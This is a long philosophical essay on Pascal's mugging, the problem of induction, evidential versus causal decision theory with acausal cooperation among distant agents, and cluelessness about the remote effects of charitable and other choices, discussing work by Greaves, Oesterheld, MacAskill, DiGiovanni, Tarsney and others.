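Some commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed with each other because they had different parts of this calculation in mind. One argued that a being who could break the laws of reality would have better uses for his powers than asking for small change, so the mugger's threat counts against his story. That may be right about whether he has the powers, but it doesn't answer the commenter who said that muggers are more likely to kill if you refuse than if you comply. The threat is evidence about which choice is more likely to lead to the killings, unless it is exactly as likely to come from someone who kills those who pay as from someone who kills those who refuse. With 10^50 lives at stake, even a small difference between those likelihoods matters.

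Still, this example depends on the ratio of 2% to 1%, and we get our idea of that ratio from people, because nobody has observed beings from outside our world making threats. One commenter pointed out that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person. If he is telling the truth, what we know about people may not apply to him, and if he isn't, he has started with an outrageous lie told for profit. Someone answered that he would still be a thinking being, so the connection between his words and his acts should be weaker than in humans but not absent. Another thought he might be making threats only to test us.

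In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, they disagreed about whether to draw an arrow to the mechanism that connects a speaker's intentions to his words. If that mechanism works at all similarly in him, his words count in favor of paying. If the agent has no view about his motives, its credal set may include ratios above and below 1, and the difference remains undetermined even after he speaks.

A message could in principle provide better evidence. A commenter on *Pascal's mugging and Bayes* imagined a world whose laws fix the exact number of people at stake, so that the number works like a password that a liar wouldn't know. An agent that could work out the number independently would then have strong evidence that the speaker knows about the people. To rely on his advice, the agent would also need some evidence that he means them well.

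### Assumptions that no observation of the target can supply

An observer among the distant people could measure the proportion of each type, and we might estimate it from what we know of their ancestors. We can also choose acts for which the proportion doesn't matter, such as packing a drug that helps everyone. It is harder to avoid assuming that the same laws and mechanisms hold where we can't look. No test we run here can establish that assumption, and by definition we can't run one there.

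This is a case of a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. When we infer from things we have observed to things we haven't, we assume that the unobserved ones will resemble the others. We can't prove this by logic, since nature could change its course without contradiction. We also can't prove it by pointing out that the assumption has worked so far, since we would need the same assumption to conclude that it will keep working. A commenter on *Belief in the Implied Invisible* made a similar objection to the photon example. Yudkowsky had said that the photon's disappearance would violate the conservation of energy, but we believe in conservation only because it has held wherever we have checked. If photons did vanish beyond the horizon, the law would be false.

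*Special theory of regularity* (2022) treats laws of nature as descriptions of observed phenomena, and concludes that we should claim them only for the observable universe, since we have no data about anything beyond it. By Ord's estimate of how fast the observable region grows, the laws would then cover about 25 more galaxies' worth of primordial gas each year. It would be odd for the reach of physics to depend on where we live and what year it is. The restriction also doesn't exclude the colonists, because the region we can affect lies well inside the region we can observe. To exclude them, we would have to restrict the laws to events that someone here will observe, which would also exclude what happens in a locked room after everyone who knows about it has died.

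*Concluding Perspective* argues by small steps that things no one can observe may still be real. Some galaxies are too faint for today's telescopes, some will become visible only in the remote future, and some will never become visible. It asks why the last should be any less real than those that will appear in a trillion years. The final step extends the argument to universes completely disjoint from ours. Every step gives some reason to believe that these things exist, but the last gives less reason to think our acts affect them, because galaxies from the same Big Bang share a history with us and a disjoint universe may share nothing. Even a common origin may not be enough for our acts to have an effect. According to *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, some theories of the early universe predict distant domains in which the parameters of physics have different values. Those domains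 would lie beyond our visual horizon, so our acts could not reach them either.

Hume's problem of induction applies as much to predictions about tomorrow's dinner as to predictions about a colony in another supercluster, so it can't be a special reason to ignore people we will never observe. In practice, though, we find out when we are wrong about dinner. No report would ever reach us that a drug had failed beyond the horizon, so we could go on sending it forever.

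A zero-data agent is worse off than Hume's reader, who wondered whether the sun would rise again but had at least seen it rise before. The agent has no laws to extend, no study results to apply elsewhere and no experience of speakers. Even if its designer gives it a prior that strongly favors worlds in which the same laws hold everywhere, it cannot infer from uniformity alone whether typing saves people or kills them. A world in which typing always saves people is as uniform as one in which it always kills them.

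## Can correlation with distant agents replace causal influence?

On Ord's figures, nothing anyone does now can reach people more than 16.5 billion light years away. Some decision theorists think an agent's choice can still affect what the agent should expect to happen to those people. Some of those people may reason much as the agent does and face similar choices, so an agent who decides to help a stranger gains a little evidence that distant agents help strangers too. Whether such evidence is a reason to help depends on how we define expected utility.

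### Causes and evidence

In *causal decision theory*, an agent judges an act by the outcomes it would bring about. In *evidential decision theory*, the agent judges it by the outcomes it is evidence for. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, write the two expected values of an act a in nearly the same way:

causal: Σ P(a ⇒ o) × V(o)

evidential: Σ P(o | a) × V(o).

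Both sums are over the possible outcomes o, and V(o) is the value of o. P(a ⇒ o) is the probability that o would happen if the agent were to do a, and P(o | a) is the probability of o given that the agent does a.

The two formulas disagree in a case called Moral Newcomb. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds either ten doses or none. You can take B alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled B if she expected you to take it alone, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Taking B alone has an evidential value of 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives, against 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 for taking both. But the causal formula favors taking both, because the doses are already in place and taking both saves one more person whatever B contains.

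The formula given at the start for the difference in expected utility is causal because it uses the same P(h) for both acts. The evidential version replaces P(h) with P(h | a) for one act and P(h | b) for the other. Hypotheses on which both acts have equal utility can then add a great deal to the difference, because doing a may make the hypotheses with higher utility more probable than doing b would.

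### A billion similar agents

Imagine a billion distant agents who each decide whether to help someone nearby. You face the same choice, and helping, compared with refusing, raises the probability that each of them helps by one in a million. The expected number of them who help then rises by

10^9 × 10^−6 = 1,000.

If each act of help saves one life, helping saves 1,001 more lives than refusing on the evidential formula and one more on the causal formula.

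Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, makes a similar calculation with a stronger correlation. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, that agent can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. He argues that this is usually not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the small probability applies separately to very many agents.

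That depends on where the correlation comes from. If each agent independently has a one-in-a-million chance of reasoning exactly as you do, then between 900 and 1,100 of them almost certainly do, and you can infer their choices from yours. If there is a single one-in-a-million chance that all billion reason as you do, the expected gain is still 1,000 acts of help, but all of it comes from one very improbable possibility, as the mugger's reward did.

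The figure of 1,000 also assumes that the agents exist, that they resemble you, that their choices tend to match yours, and that their acts do some good. A universal prior gives some weight to worlds with a billion agents of any describable kind, so even for an agent without data, the expected number of similar agents is above zero. That number depends on the reference machine. People have better grounds for an estimate because they have observed many galaxies and know that reasoning like theirs has evolved at least once.

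In the extreme case where another agent runs exactly the same deterministic program on the same input, we can conclude without observation that it must make the same choice. To draw conclusions about the choices of agents who are only roughly alike, we need to know something about how minds develop and what motivates them.

### Cooperating without contact

Oesterheld starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty players each send in C or D without communicating. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone sends C and $5 if everyone sends D. But a player gets $5 more by sending D whatever the others do, so causal decision theory recommends D.

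Now suppose the players know that they think alike. Let d be the amount by which sending C instead of D raises the probability that each other player sends C. On the evidential formula, C is better if 19 × $2 × d is more than $5, so d must be above about 0.13. For exact copies, d is 1. Hofstadter called cooperation based on this kind of reasoning *superrationality*.

Oesterheld doubts that correlations between people on Earth are often strong enough, but thinks that weak ones add up in a very large universe. He is mainly interested in correlations between agents with different values. For example, someone who cares only about reducing suffering might live where little suffering remains. She can do one more unit of good by her own standards, or 100 units by the standards of distant agents who care about art. A distant art lover may face the reverse choice, because he lives where suffering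 can be easily relieved. If they reason alike, her choice to help him is evidence that he helps her. With only this one partner, she comes out ahead if helping him raises the probability that he helps her by more than one percentage point.

For this trade she needs some idea of what distant agents value. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about that, mainly by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. An agent with no data doesn't have this evidence.

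Her reasons for being generous also matter, because acting for a particular reason gives you evidence only about agents who share it. Someone who cooperates because of this argument gets evidence only about others who accept it. *Acausal trade*, a 2017 post on cooperation between agents that cannot interact, argues that distant agents know nothing about you beyond statistics on what kinds of agent are likely to exist. If you are unlike most of them, your choice may tell you very little about theirs, and it may be rational not to cooperate.

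Observing the other agents can remove the reason to cooperate. In one of Oesterheld's variations on the game, a postal worker who predicts players almost perfectly tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen will send D. Your choice then gives you hardly any further evidence about them, so you no longer have reason to send C. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power", and he thinks players should commit in advance to sending C whatever they later hear. This problem doesn't arise with agents beyond the horizon, since no news of their choices will ever reach us.

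### Agents who do the opposite

Some distant agents might tend to refuse when you help, but Oesterheld finds this implausible as a general pattern. Suppose you think that 0.1% of the evolved agents who have considered his argument cooperate, and you then learn that one of them, chosen at random, does. You would surely raise your estimate a little. If that agent's choice were negatively correlated with the others', you would have to lower your estimate instead.

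Negative correlation also has a mathematical limit. Three agents can't all do the opposite of one another, because if B and C both do the opposite of A, they do the same as each other. Oesterheld shows that among n agents, the average covariance between two agents' choices (a measure of how much they vary together) can't be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), although it can be as high as 1/4.

The same reasoning gives a stronger result for a prior that treats you and the other n − 1 agents alike. Let X be 1 if you help and 0 if you refuse, and let K be the total number of agents who help, including you. Then

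E(K | you help) − E(K | you refuse) = Var(K) / (n × Var(X)),

where E is the expected value and Var is the variance, which is never negative. So helping can't lower the expected total. At worst, your help comes with one less act of help from the others, which cancels yours. At best, all n agents do as you do.

A prior can therefore rule out a harmful correlation without any observations. But someone has to choose a prior that treats the agents alike, and that choice is another use of the principle of indifference. Oesterheld makes a similar exception for anyone with reason to think they are special.

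Even then, the prior doesn't establish that the acts do good. Suppose a billion agents are deciding whether to type QWERTYUIOP, the correlation is again one in a million, and each agent's typing saves v lives in expectation. Your typing then has an evidential value of 1,001 × v. If v is zero, as McCabe believed, the total is zero. If v is positive on machine U and negative on machine V, the total is still undetermined. When everyone's act has the same expected effect, correlation can multiply a reason the agent already has but can't create one. Helping a stranger is a better candidate than typing because we have observed the effects of helping.

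### A wager on the evidential theory

MacAskill and colleagues argue that altruists should usually follow evidential decision theory even if they think it is probably false. In Moral Newcomb, taking B alone is better by 8.8 lives on the evidential theory and worse by one life on the causal theory. Someone who gives the evidential theory a 1% probability would weigh 0.088 lives (0.01 × 8.8) against 0.99 lives (0.99 × 1) and take both boxes.

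Distant agents who face similar choices raise the evidential stakes but leave the causal stakes at one life. If taking B alone raises the probability that each of them does the same by 1%, about 1,025 such agents make the two sides equal. With more than that, the altruist should take B alone. MacAskill and colleagues think such numbers are conservative, given an estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives.

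The argument requires agents to hedge between decision theories by weighing the stakes against their credence in each theory. MacAskill and colleagues give reasons for hedging but consider the question open. An agent who is unsure which decision theory is right may also be unsure how to hedge, then how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on without end.

MacAskill and colleagues also consider an evil twin who always chooses as you do, but gives his winnings to an organization that undoes your charity's work. If he wins half as much as you, he halves the evidential stakes. Many such twins could reverse the evidential recommendation, as could many agents who do the opposite of what you do. They reply that it would be "a rather striking coincidence" if agents who tend to match your choice and agents who tend to do the opposite were equally common. If agents who tend to do the opposite were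 more common, the evidential theory would recommend taking both boxes, but the stakes would still be high.

This reply is about the actual numbers, but the agent's decision depends on its expectations. Suppose you are sure that one group outnumbers the other by a million, but you think each is equally likely to be the larger. The expected surplus is zero even though the real one isn't, as with Greaves's random walk. MacAskill and colleagues give a better reply. They argue that unless you have reason to think you are special, you should expect the agents who choose as you do to be the larger group. That supports uneven expectations about how agents choose, but it is a weaker guide to their values, since agents who reason alike may want very different things.

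If the universe is infinite, infinitely many agents may choose exactly as you do, and infinitely many lives are saved whichever act you choose. MacAskill and colleagues therefore compare the acts' expected value within larger and larger regions centered on you. If one act is better in every region above some size, they count it as better overall. But the ranking can reverse if the people saved by agents who do the opposite are moved closer to you, even though the move leaves nobody better or worse off. The infinite series of rescues and slaughters had the same problem, because its total depended on the order of the terms.

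### When to look for evidence about a correlation

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden asks when an evidential reasoner should pay to find out how strong a correlation is. In one case, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3, and a test can show how strongly their choices are correlated. Alice's paying raises the probability that Bob pays by 0.5 after one test result and by 0.1 after the other.

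If both results are equally likely, the average is 0.3, and paying without the test is worth −$1 + 0.3 × $3 = −$0.10. Taking the test and paying only after the favorable result is worth 0.5 × (−$1 + 0.5 × $3) = $0.25, minus the cost of the test. So Alice and Bob should both take the test if it costs less than $0.25. The test might show whether Bob's decision procedure resembles Alice's. Or Alice might already know both procedures and need to work out what one implies about the other, which Finnveden expects to be much harder to model.

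The results are stranger when the correlations run only one way. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Carol's and Carol's about Alice's, but not the reverse. Alice should then send money to Carol, because doing so is evidence that Bob will send money to Alice. She also gains from learning whether Carol's choice is evidence about her own, but not from learning whether her own is evidence about Bob's, a conclusion Finnveden calls "quite wild".

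He assumes that nobody observes or predicts anyone else's choice, and that choices are correlated only because the agents believe they may be following similar algorithms. He warns that his results would probably fail for arbitrary priors with "unjustified correlations".

That second assumption matters a lot for an agent without data. A designer could give the agent a prior under which remote people are more likely to survive if it types, even though nothing connects its typing to their survival and no distant agent is involved. The evidential formula would count this correlation like any other. Finnveden's assumption excludes it, but the agent has no observations from which to learn that the correlation is unjustified. At most, it might know its own program and reason about what other copies of that program would do.

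### The causal theorist's reply

A causal theorist can accept that all these correlations exist but deny that they are reasons to act. The distant agents will do the same thing whether or not you help. For outcomes that depend only on those agents, P(a ⇒ o) is the same for both acts, so they contribute exactly zero to the difference between the acts. McCabe can therefore get this zero for people outside the region we can affect without using the principle of indifference.

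*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022, *Ergo*) illustrates the causal view with an imaginary gene that causes both smoking and cancer. If smoking itself is harmless, giving it up is evidence that you lack the gene, but it doesn't protect you from cancer. Evidential theorists often answer that the gene works by producing an urge to smoke, so once you know how strong your urge is, your choice gives you no further evidence about the gene.

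But this answer could weaken the case for cooperating at a distance. If evolution gave you and distant agents the same generous inclinations, and you can already feel yours, then your choice may give you no further evidence about what they will do. Oesterheld thinks the case of similar algorithms is different, because the connection between their outputs is logical and doesn't come from a common cause. That is convincing for exact copies, but it is harder to say how strong the logical connection is between agents who are only slightly alike.

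Vassend also argues that evidential theorists must explain where their conditional probabilities come from. Mathematically, these can be whatever we like. An evidential theorist could set the probability of cancer given smoking equal to the probability of cancer if someone made you smoke. Doing this in every case would make the evidential theory always agree with the causal one. If the theories are to differ, evidential theorists have to say which conditional probabilities the evidence justifies.

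Vassend's main example is a computer that sometimes freezes and that you don't know how to repair. Suppose it has worked in two weeks out of three. Leaving it alone won't change its chance of working next week, but tinkering would lower that chance to one in three. In a single probability function, the overall chance that it works is an average of the chances given each act, weighted by how likely you are to do each. This average is below two thirds unless you are certain to leave the computer alone. So you can't use the record to set the overall probability at two thirds and also say that leaving the computer alone makes no difference to it. Vassend thinks only causal reasoning can justify both claims.

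An evidential theorist can reply that the theory tells people how to use conditional probabilities, not how to find them. That reply may be enough in the computer case, since you could ask someone who has watched many people tinker with computers. But nobody has a record of distant agents' choices to compare with their own, so the figure of one in a million has to come from a judgment about similarity.

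Another evidential reasoner might judge the correlation to be one in a trillion. Suppose that, in a trade like Oesterheld's, someone gives up the chance to save ten people here to promote what a billion distant agents value, and that each of those agents who does the same saves one person in return. She expects to gain 1,000 lives for the ten if she judges the correlation to be one in a million, but only a thousandth of a life if she judges it to be one in a trillion.

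## What follows for real choices with unforeseeable remote effects?

Unlike a zero-data agent, someone choosing a charity or voting on a tax knows a good deal about what the act will do in the next few years, and usually has some evidence about later effects too. But that evidence often points both ways, and the reasons on each side are not symmetrical. This makes exact cancellation even harder to defend than it was for McCabe's keystrokes.

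### Reasons on both sides

Greaves calls this "complex" cluelessness, in contrast to the simple kind, in which every story has a precise counterpart. A choice between two acts is complex in her sense if it meets three conditions:

- We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
- We have some reasons to think the opposite.
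- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because of the deaths it prevents among children under five, and they leave out most other effects. But a child who survives may live another 60 years and have children of their own. Lower child mortality also changes how many children other families have. If the result is a larger population, that could be good or bad for everyone else, and Greaves thinks there are reasonable arguments on both sides. The total effect on other people could be much larger than the benefit to the child. She also mentions the worry that if outsiders pay for health services, governments may provide less and their citizens may demand less of them.

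Greaves denies that a donor can settle the matter by giving "a larger population is better" and "a larger population is worse" a probability of 1/2 each. Her reason is that swapping the acts does not turn the arguments that the world has too many people into the arguments that it has too few. She says no plausible principle requires equal credence in a claim and its denial whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

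Greaves suggests that a donor in this position has a credal set, and that which act is best depends on which member of the set is used. She then asks why the choice feels uncomfortable. If both acts are simply permitted, the donor is like Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay, and most people in that position would happily pick a pile. She thinks a more promising answer is that it is indeterminate whether each act is permitted. But she isn't sure that the discomfort is justified, because the same three conditions hold when someone chooses a degree course or decides whether to have children, and most people learn to live with some arbitrariness in those choices.

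Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) applies maximality, the rule that permits an act unless another is better on every member of the credal set, to charitable giving, whose indirect effects are vast and obscure. Suppose one charity saves ten lives now and another saves one, and the difference between their remote effects is somewhere from −1,000 to +1,000 lives. The total difference then runs from −991 to +1,009, so on Mogensen's argument a donor may have no determinate preference for the first charity, even though it does ten times as much measurable good. A commenter in *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, a 2026 discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited Mogensen and Greaves for the view that we cannot tell whether giving to effective health charities is good overall, and called that view one of the most widely shared in this literature.

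### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Donors can at least list the arguments about population. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on the same forum, thinks the deeper problem is unawareness, which means not having thought of some possibilities at all. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that besides being uncertain about which future will happen, we cannot conceive of many of the relevant ones. Those we do conceive of are often too vague to evaluate. For example, "people colonize space" covers both very good and very bad outcomes.

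*Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (June 2026) sets out the argument in premises. The argument concerns preferences based on an impartial comparison of consequences, which counts everyone's welfare equally, wherever and whenever they live.

1. The normative premise: to justify such a preference for act A over act B, it is not enough that A seems good by some rule of thumb. We need grounds to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
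2. The conceptual premise: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument that this idealized self would rank A above B, below B or level with B. We should then neither assign the acts precise expected values nor force ourselves to guess which is higher.
3. The empirical premise: our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

He concludes that we are not justified in preferring any act to any other on impartial grounds.

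An example shows how little unawareness this takes. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 1% chance that something she has never thought of will determine how her gift turns out, and that otherwise the gift saves five lives. Let x be the average number of lives it saves in the cases she hasn't thought of. Its expected value is

0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × x,

which is positive only if x is above −495. If the gift might affect billions of future people, she can't rule out an average of −495 without evaluating possibilities that she can't describe.

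An ideal agent with a universal prior doesn't have this difficulty, because its list of hypotheses is complete, though it may have no good reason for the weights it gives them. The donor has evidence but is working from an incomplete list.

Some people, including MacAskill according to DiGiovanni, reply that we should treat the unknown effects as canceling in expectation because we don't know whether they are good or bad on balance. DiGiovanni answers that discovering one effect should change our beliefs about the effects we haven't discovered. If a donor learns that some families fish with their bed nets and damage the fishery, she has some reason to suspect other harms of the same type. This alone doesn't show that the unknown effects were unbalanced in expectation beforehand, since she might equally have discovered a benefit. But donors have already made many discoveries, some encouraging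 and some not, and it would be surprising if these left the expected value of the remaining unknown effects at exactly zero.

DiGiovanni doesn't think unawareness undermines every decision. He argues that in local decisions, such as how to cook dinner, we understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a long record of success, so we can trust our judgment to allow for what we may have missed. He draws the line where the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, objects that it is unclear where this line falls, and that an impartial comparison is justified in at least some contrived situations.

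In the discussion thread, DiGiovanni applied the conclusion even to an extreme case. Someone asked him to compare murdering the 100 people best placed to reduce our uncertainty about such questions with giving them a $10 million grant from money that would otherwise pay for torture. He agreed that we should prefer the grant, all things considered, but denied that the total consequences justify the preference. When asked whether he had ever done anything that should have been preferable to an alternative because of its total consequences, he said he thought not. He made an exception for an imaginary person trapped in a box, whose acts have no effects outside it, but couldn't think of a real case like this.

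*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) calls this an extremely strong skeptical claim. It argues that examples of hard questions show that we may easily be wrong about the consequences of our acts, but don't rule out that further inquiry could help. That seems right as a criticism of anyone who treats the empirical premise as permanently established. But DiGiovanni's premise is about our present understanding, and a donor has to decide using that.

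### Ripples, persistence and reversal

The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (August 17 to 23, 2026) collected replies to DiGiovanni. Some tried to show that what we know about near-term effects is also evidence about the total effect.

An older way to do this is to assume that effects fade. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that, after enough time, the effects of an act are only trivial changes spread over a wide area. J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1973 that remote consequences approach zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond". If they were right, a donor could ignore the far future because little of the difference between two acts would lie there.

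Greaves calls this assumption implausible. In her example of helping an old lady across the road, a short delay changes who is born, and most of what those people do over a lifetime matters more than the help. The number of changed identities grows from one generation to the next, because each new person delays and meets others.

One 2026 entrant defended a more modest claim about persistence. Remote effects may be enormous, but the good that some kinds of act do tends to lead to more good, so we have reason to expect that the act with the better near-term effects is also better overall. The entrant's example is education. Someone who learns to read can learn other things more easily, notice mistakes and use the skill almost anywhere. Later effects also depend on people's decisions, and even selfish people try to avoid disasters that would harm them or their families. People therefore tend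 to resist the worst consequences, but nobody has a comparable motive to prevent good ones.

A critic replied that education helps people who do harm as well as those who prevent it. It might hasten dangerous technologies, or help people farm more animals in worse conditions. The entrant answered that some education, such as teaching people to recognize their own biases, is more likely to do good than education in general. This is the right kind of reason, because it concerns whether the effects are good or bad. But someone has to make the case separately for each type of act, since the factors that spread a benefit can also spread a harm.

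Even an unlikely reversal may determine whether an act's expected value is positive or negative. Suppose a school has a 99% chance of adding five units of good and a 1% chance of leading to a loss of 1,000 units. Its expected value is 4.95 − 10, or −5.05. To rank acts by their near-term effects, the entrant must show that the expected loss from a reversal is smaller than the near-term advantage, which is much harder than showing that reversals are rare.

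Christian Tarsney models fading influence differently in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future mainly determine what we ought to do. In his model, an act slightly raises the probability that the world is in a better state rather than a worse one, for instance that civilization survives some danger. Later events can wipe out the difference. The civilization that survived might perish in the next disaster, or the world might have recovered without help. Tarsney supposes that such events arrive at a constant rate r per year, so the probability that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt).

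If the difference is worth v per year for as long as it lasts, its total expected value is v/r. At a rate of 1% per year, an effect has a 37% chance of lasting a century and a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of lasting a millennium, and its total value is that of 100 years. Tarsney also considers a civilization that spreads through space, so that the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. The total is then proportional to

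∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴,

and a rate ten times lower makes it 10,000 times larger.

This differs from the ripples on a pond because what fades is the probability that the act still makes a difference to which state the world is in. The difference itself can stay as large as ever, or grow. The result therefore depends heavily on r, which nobody knows. Take the simpler case, in which the value stays constant, and suppose that a donor is 99% sure that r is 1% per year and gives the remaining 1% to a rate of one in a million. The expected duration is

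0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,099 years,

and about 99% of it comes from the possibility she considers improbable. Tarsney's own conclusion is mixed in a similar way. The case for acting on the far future looks strong for someone who maximizes expected value and accepts relying on minuscule probabilities, but on some plausible views of the world it needs those probabilities.

Tarsney's model answers the worry that our effects on the far future won't last long enough to matter. It doesn't help us tell whether those effects are good or bad, because it starts from a state we already take to be better and an act we already think makes that state more likely. A donor who is clueless on both points could run the same calculation with the sign reversed.

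### Ignoring what we are unaware of

Another common reply is that we should carry on as before. If the argument from unawareness is wrong, some acts are better than others, and we should do what we would have done anyway. If it is right, no act is better than another on impartial grounds, so we lose nothing by doing the same.

DiGiovanni answers that the argument leaves other reasons for acting intact, such as honesty and compassion. Someone who would lie to fund a speculative project loses a justification for the lie if the project's total effects give no reason for it. He also thinks "carry on" doesn't settle what to do, because the right course depends on where the argument fails. If we may ignore consequences that we are clueless about, we should probably favor near-term causes. If we should always form a best guess about the total effects, we should consider as many strange and remote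 considerations as we can. If only cautious acts remain justified, such as saving money until we know more, we should do those.

An entrant in the competition tried to give "ignore it" a definite meaning by choosing a prior for the difference in total value between two randomly chosen acts. The proposed prior is centered on zero and has a small variance, on the scale of what one person's life can contain. Strong evidence can still change this prior a great deal, but a fragile argument about vast stakes hardly changes it.

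For example, suppose the prior is a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one life. If an estimate of x lives has a standard error of s, Bayes' theorem reduces it to x/(1 + s²). An estimate that bed nets save five lives, with a standard error of half a life, becomes four lives. An estimate that a gift saves a million future lives, with a standard error of a million, becomes a millionth of a life.

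This prior is a sensible way to stop weak arguments from controlling decisions, but it is hard to accept as a description of the total difference between two acts. If Greaves is right that most acts change who exists in every later generation, the actual differences are usually enormous. The entrant could apply the prior to expected differences instead, but that would assume much of what the donor wanted to find out. The entrant defends the prior on practical grounds, as one under which good decisions are possible. Like Mason's defense of indifference, this gives us a reason to act as if remote effects were small, but no evidence that they are.

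Treating unresolved comparisons as ties would also lead to inconsistency. Suppose we can't compare giving $100 to charity A with giving $100 to charity B, or giving $100 to B with giving $200 to A. If we call both pairs equal, then giving $100 to A is as good as giving $200 to A. Yet we may be confident that giving A $200 does more good than giving it $100. A donor who ignores remote effects needs a rule that either leaves some acts unranked or leaves the same effects out of every comparison.

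### Learning by acting

Another reply is that we are often clueless, but that we stop being clueless by acting. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), a forum post from July, tests this by simulation. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the text and the code. The person who posted it chose this line of criticism from several the model proposed, then read the code and reproduced the results.

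In the first simulation, an agent can choose among ten projects of unknown value and a safe option worth zero. Each project's value per step is drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so about half the projects do harm. Whenever the agent carries out a project, it observes the value with some random error. There are 300 runs of 500 steps each.

One agent starts with a single prior and acts on it. Two others start with the same credal set, in which the expected value of each project ranges from −1.5 to +1.5. One of these two is cautious and carries out a project only if every member of the set gives it a positive expected value. The other rules out an option only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other option, then picks at random among the rest.

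| Agent | Average total value per run |
|---|---|
| Single prior | about 661 |
| Credal set, picks freely | about 670 |
| Credal set, acts only if sure | 0 |
| Picks projects at random throughout | near 0 |

An agent that knew the best project from the start would average about 770. The agent with a single prior and the free picker both come close to this, and which does better depends on the random numbers. The free picker starts with eleven options it can't rule out, has fewer than two on average after 100 steps, and ends with one. The cautious agent always takes the safe option because its range of estimates for every project includes zero, so it never sees anything that would narrow the range.

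The second simulation removes the feedback. One of two acts is exactly as good as the other is bad, and the agent guesses which is better without ever finding out whether it was right. Over 200,000 draws, agents that acted on their best guess gained an average of 0.001, with a standard error of 0.002, which was no better than tossing a coin.

This result follows from how the simulation works. Let g be +1 if the guess favors the first act and −1 if it favors the second, and let u be the value of the first act. The agent's gain is g × u. The guess is independent of the truth, so the average gain is the average of g multiplied by the average of u, and both averages are zero. The standard error is also as expected, because 1/√200,000 is about 0.002. The simulation illustrates that a guess unconnected with the truth is worthless, but it gives no evidence about whether our guesses are like that.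 Nor does it show that the expected-utility difference is zero for an agent without data, since the programmer chose values symmetric around zero.

*The Learning Trap* argues that real life is usually different, because we choose plans and not just single acts. In its third model, a familiar activity is worth 1 per step. An unfamiliar one is worth 2 per step with probability p. Otherwise it does a one-time harm of 50, and the agent then goes back to the familiar activity. Trying the unfamiliar activity has the higher expected value if p is above a threshold, which falls from 0.84 with ten steps left to 0.34 with 100 and 0.09 with 500.

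Suppose the agent's credal set allows any p from 0.15 to 0.9. With 500 steps left, even the least favorable value, p = 0.15, gives an expected gain of about 0.15 × 500 = 75 and an expected loss of a little over 0.85 × 50 = 42.5. Trying the activity is therefore better in expectation for every p in the range, so the agent has a determinate preference without settling on a value for p.

In a reply to the post, DiGiovanni made three objections. First, he had claimed that impartial consequences favor neither acting nor abstaining, which leaves the choice to rest on other moral reasons, and he had never recommended inaction. Second, becoming aware of some new considerations is much easier than becoming aware of all those that could reverse the verdict. The model assumes the latter, since a single visit reveals everything about the unfamiliar activity. Third, nobody knows how much time remains.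 If some members of the credal set expect 100 steps instead of 500, then at p = 0.15 the expected gain is only 15, and the comparison is undetermined again.

The person who posted the essay accepted the first point. They thought the remaining disagreement was factual, in particular whether getting better at predicting the next few years makes us better at predicting the distant future. DiGiovanni's second objection seems to me the strongest, and it applies most strongly to people nobody can observe. In the first simulation, the agents learn because they see how much good each project has done. A donor can see how many children survive malaria, but she will never have data on how her donation affects people a million years from now. The essay concedes that the part of an act's value that never produces feedback gives no guidance. If all the value of the projects were of that kind, the essay's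 free picker would do no better than chance.

### What the practical proposals assume

Three ways of choosing remain for someone who cares about everyone but can't tell how most of them will fare.

| Proposal | What the agent does | What it assumes about remote effects |
|---|---|---|
| Rank acts by foreseeable effects | Compares only effects that we have clear overall reason to think likelier on one act | The other effects add exactly zero to the expected difference |
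| Bracket | Leaves out the people about whom it is clueless and compares the acts for everyone else | They may be huge, but effects of unknown direction should not block a decision |
| Seek information | Investigates before choosing | Something observable indicates their direction |

Greaves answers simple cluelessness by ranking acts by their foreseeable effects, but her own bed net example shows the limits of this answer. The effects of bed nets on population are not clearly good or bad, so they are not foreseeable in her sense. But they also don't come in matching pairs, and we have no argument that they add zero.

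Jesse Clifton and co-authors (2025) developed the second proposal in *Bracketing cluelessness*. A bracketing agent sets aside the people for whom it can't say which act is better, and chooses by the effects on the others. It doesn't claim that the remote effects cancel. A donor might then give to the bed net charity because of the children it saves, even though the effect on later generations is undetermined. In the keyboard case, bracketing gives McCabe the practical result he wanted without requiring any two probabilities to match. If someone offers him five dollars to type the letters, he can set the simulated people aside and take the money.

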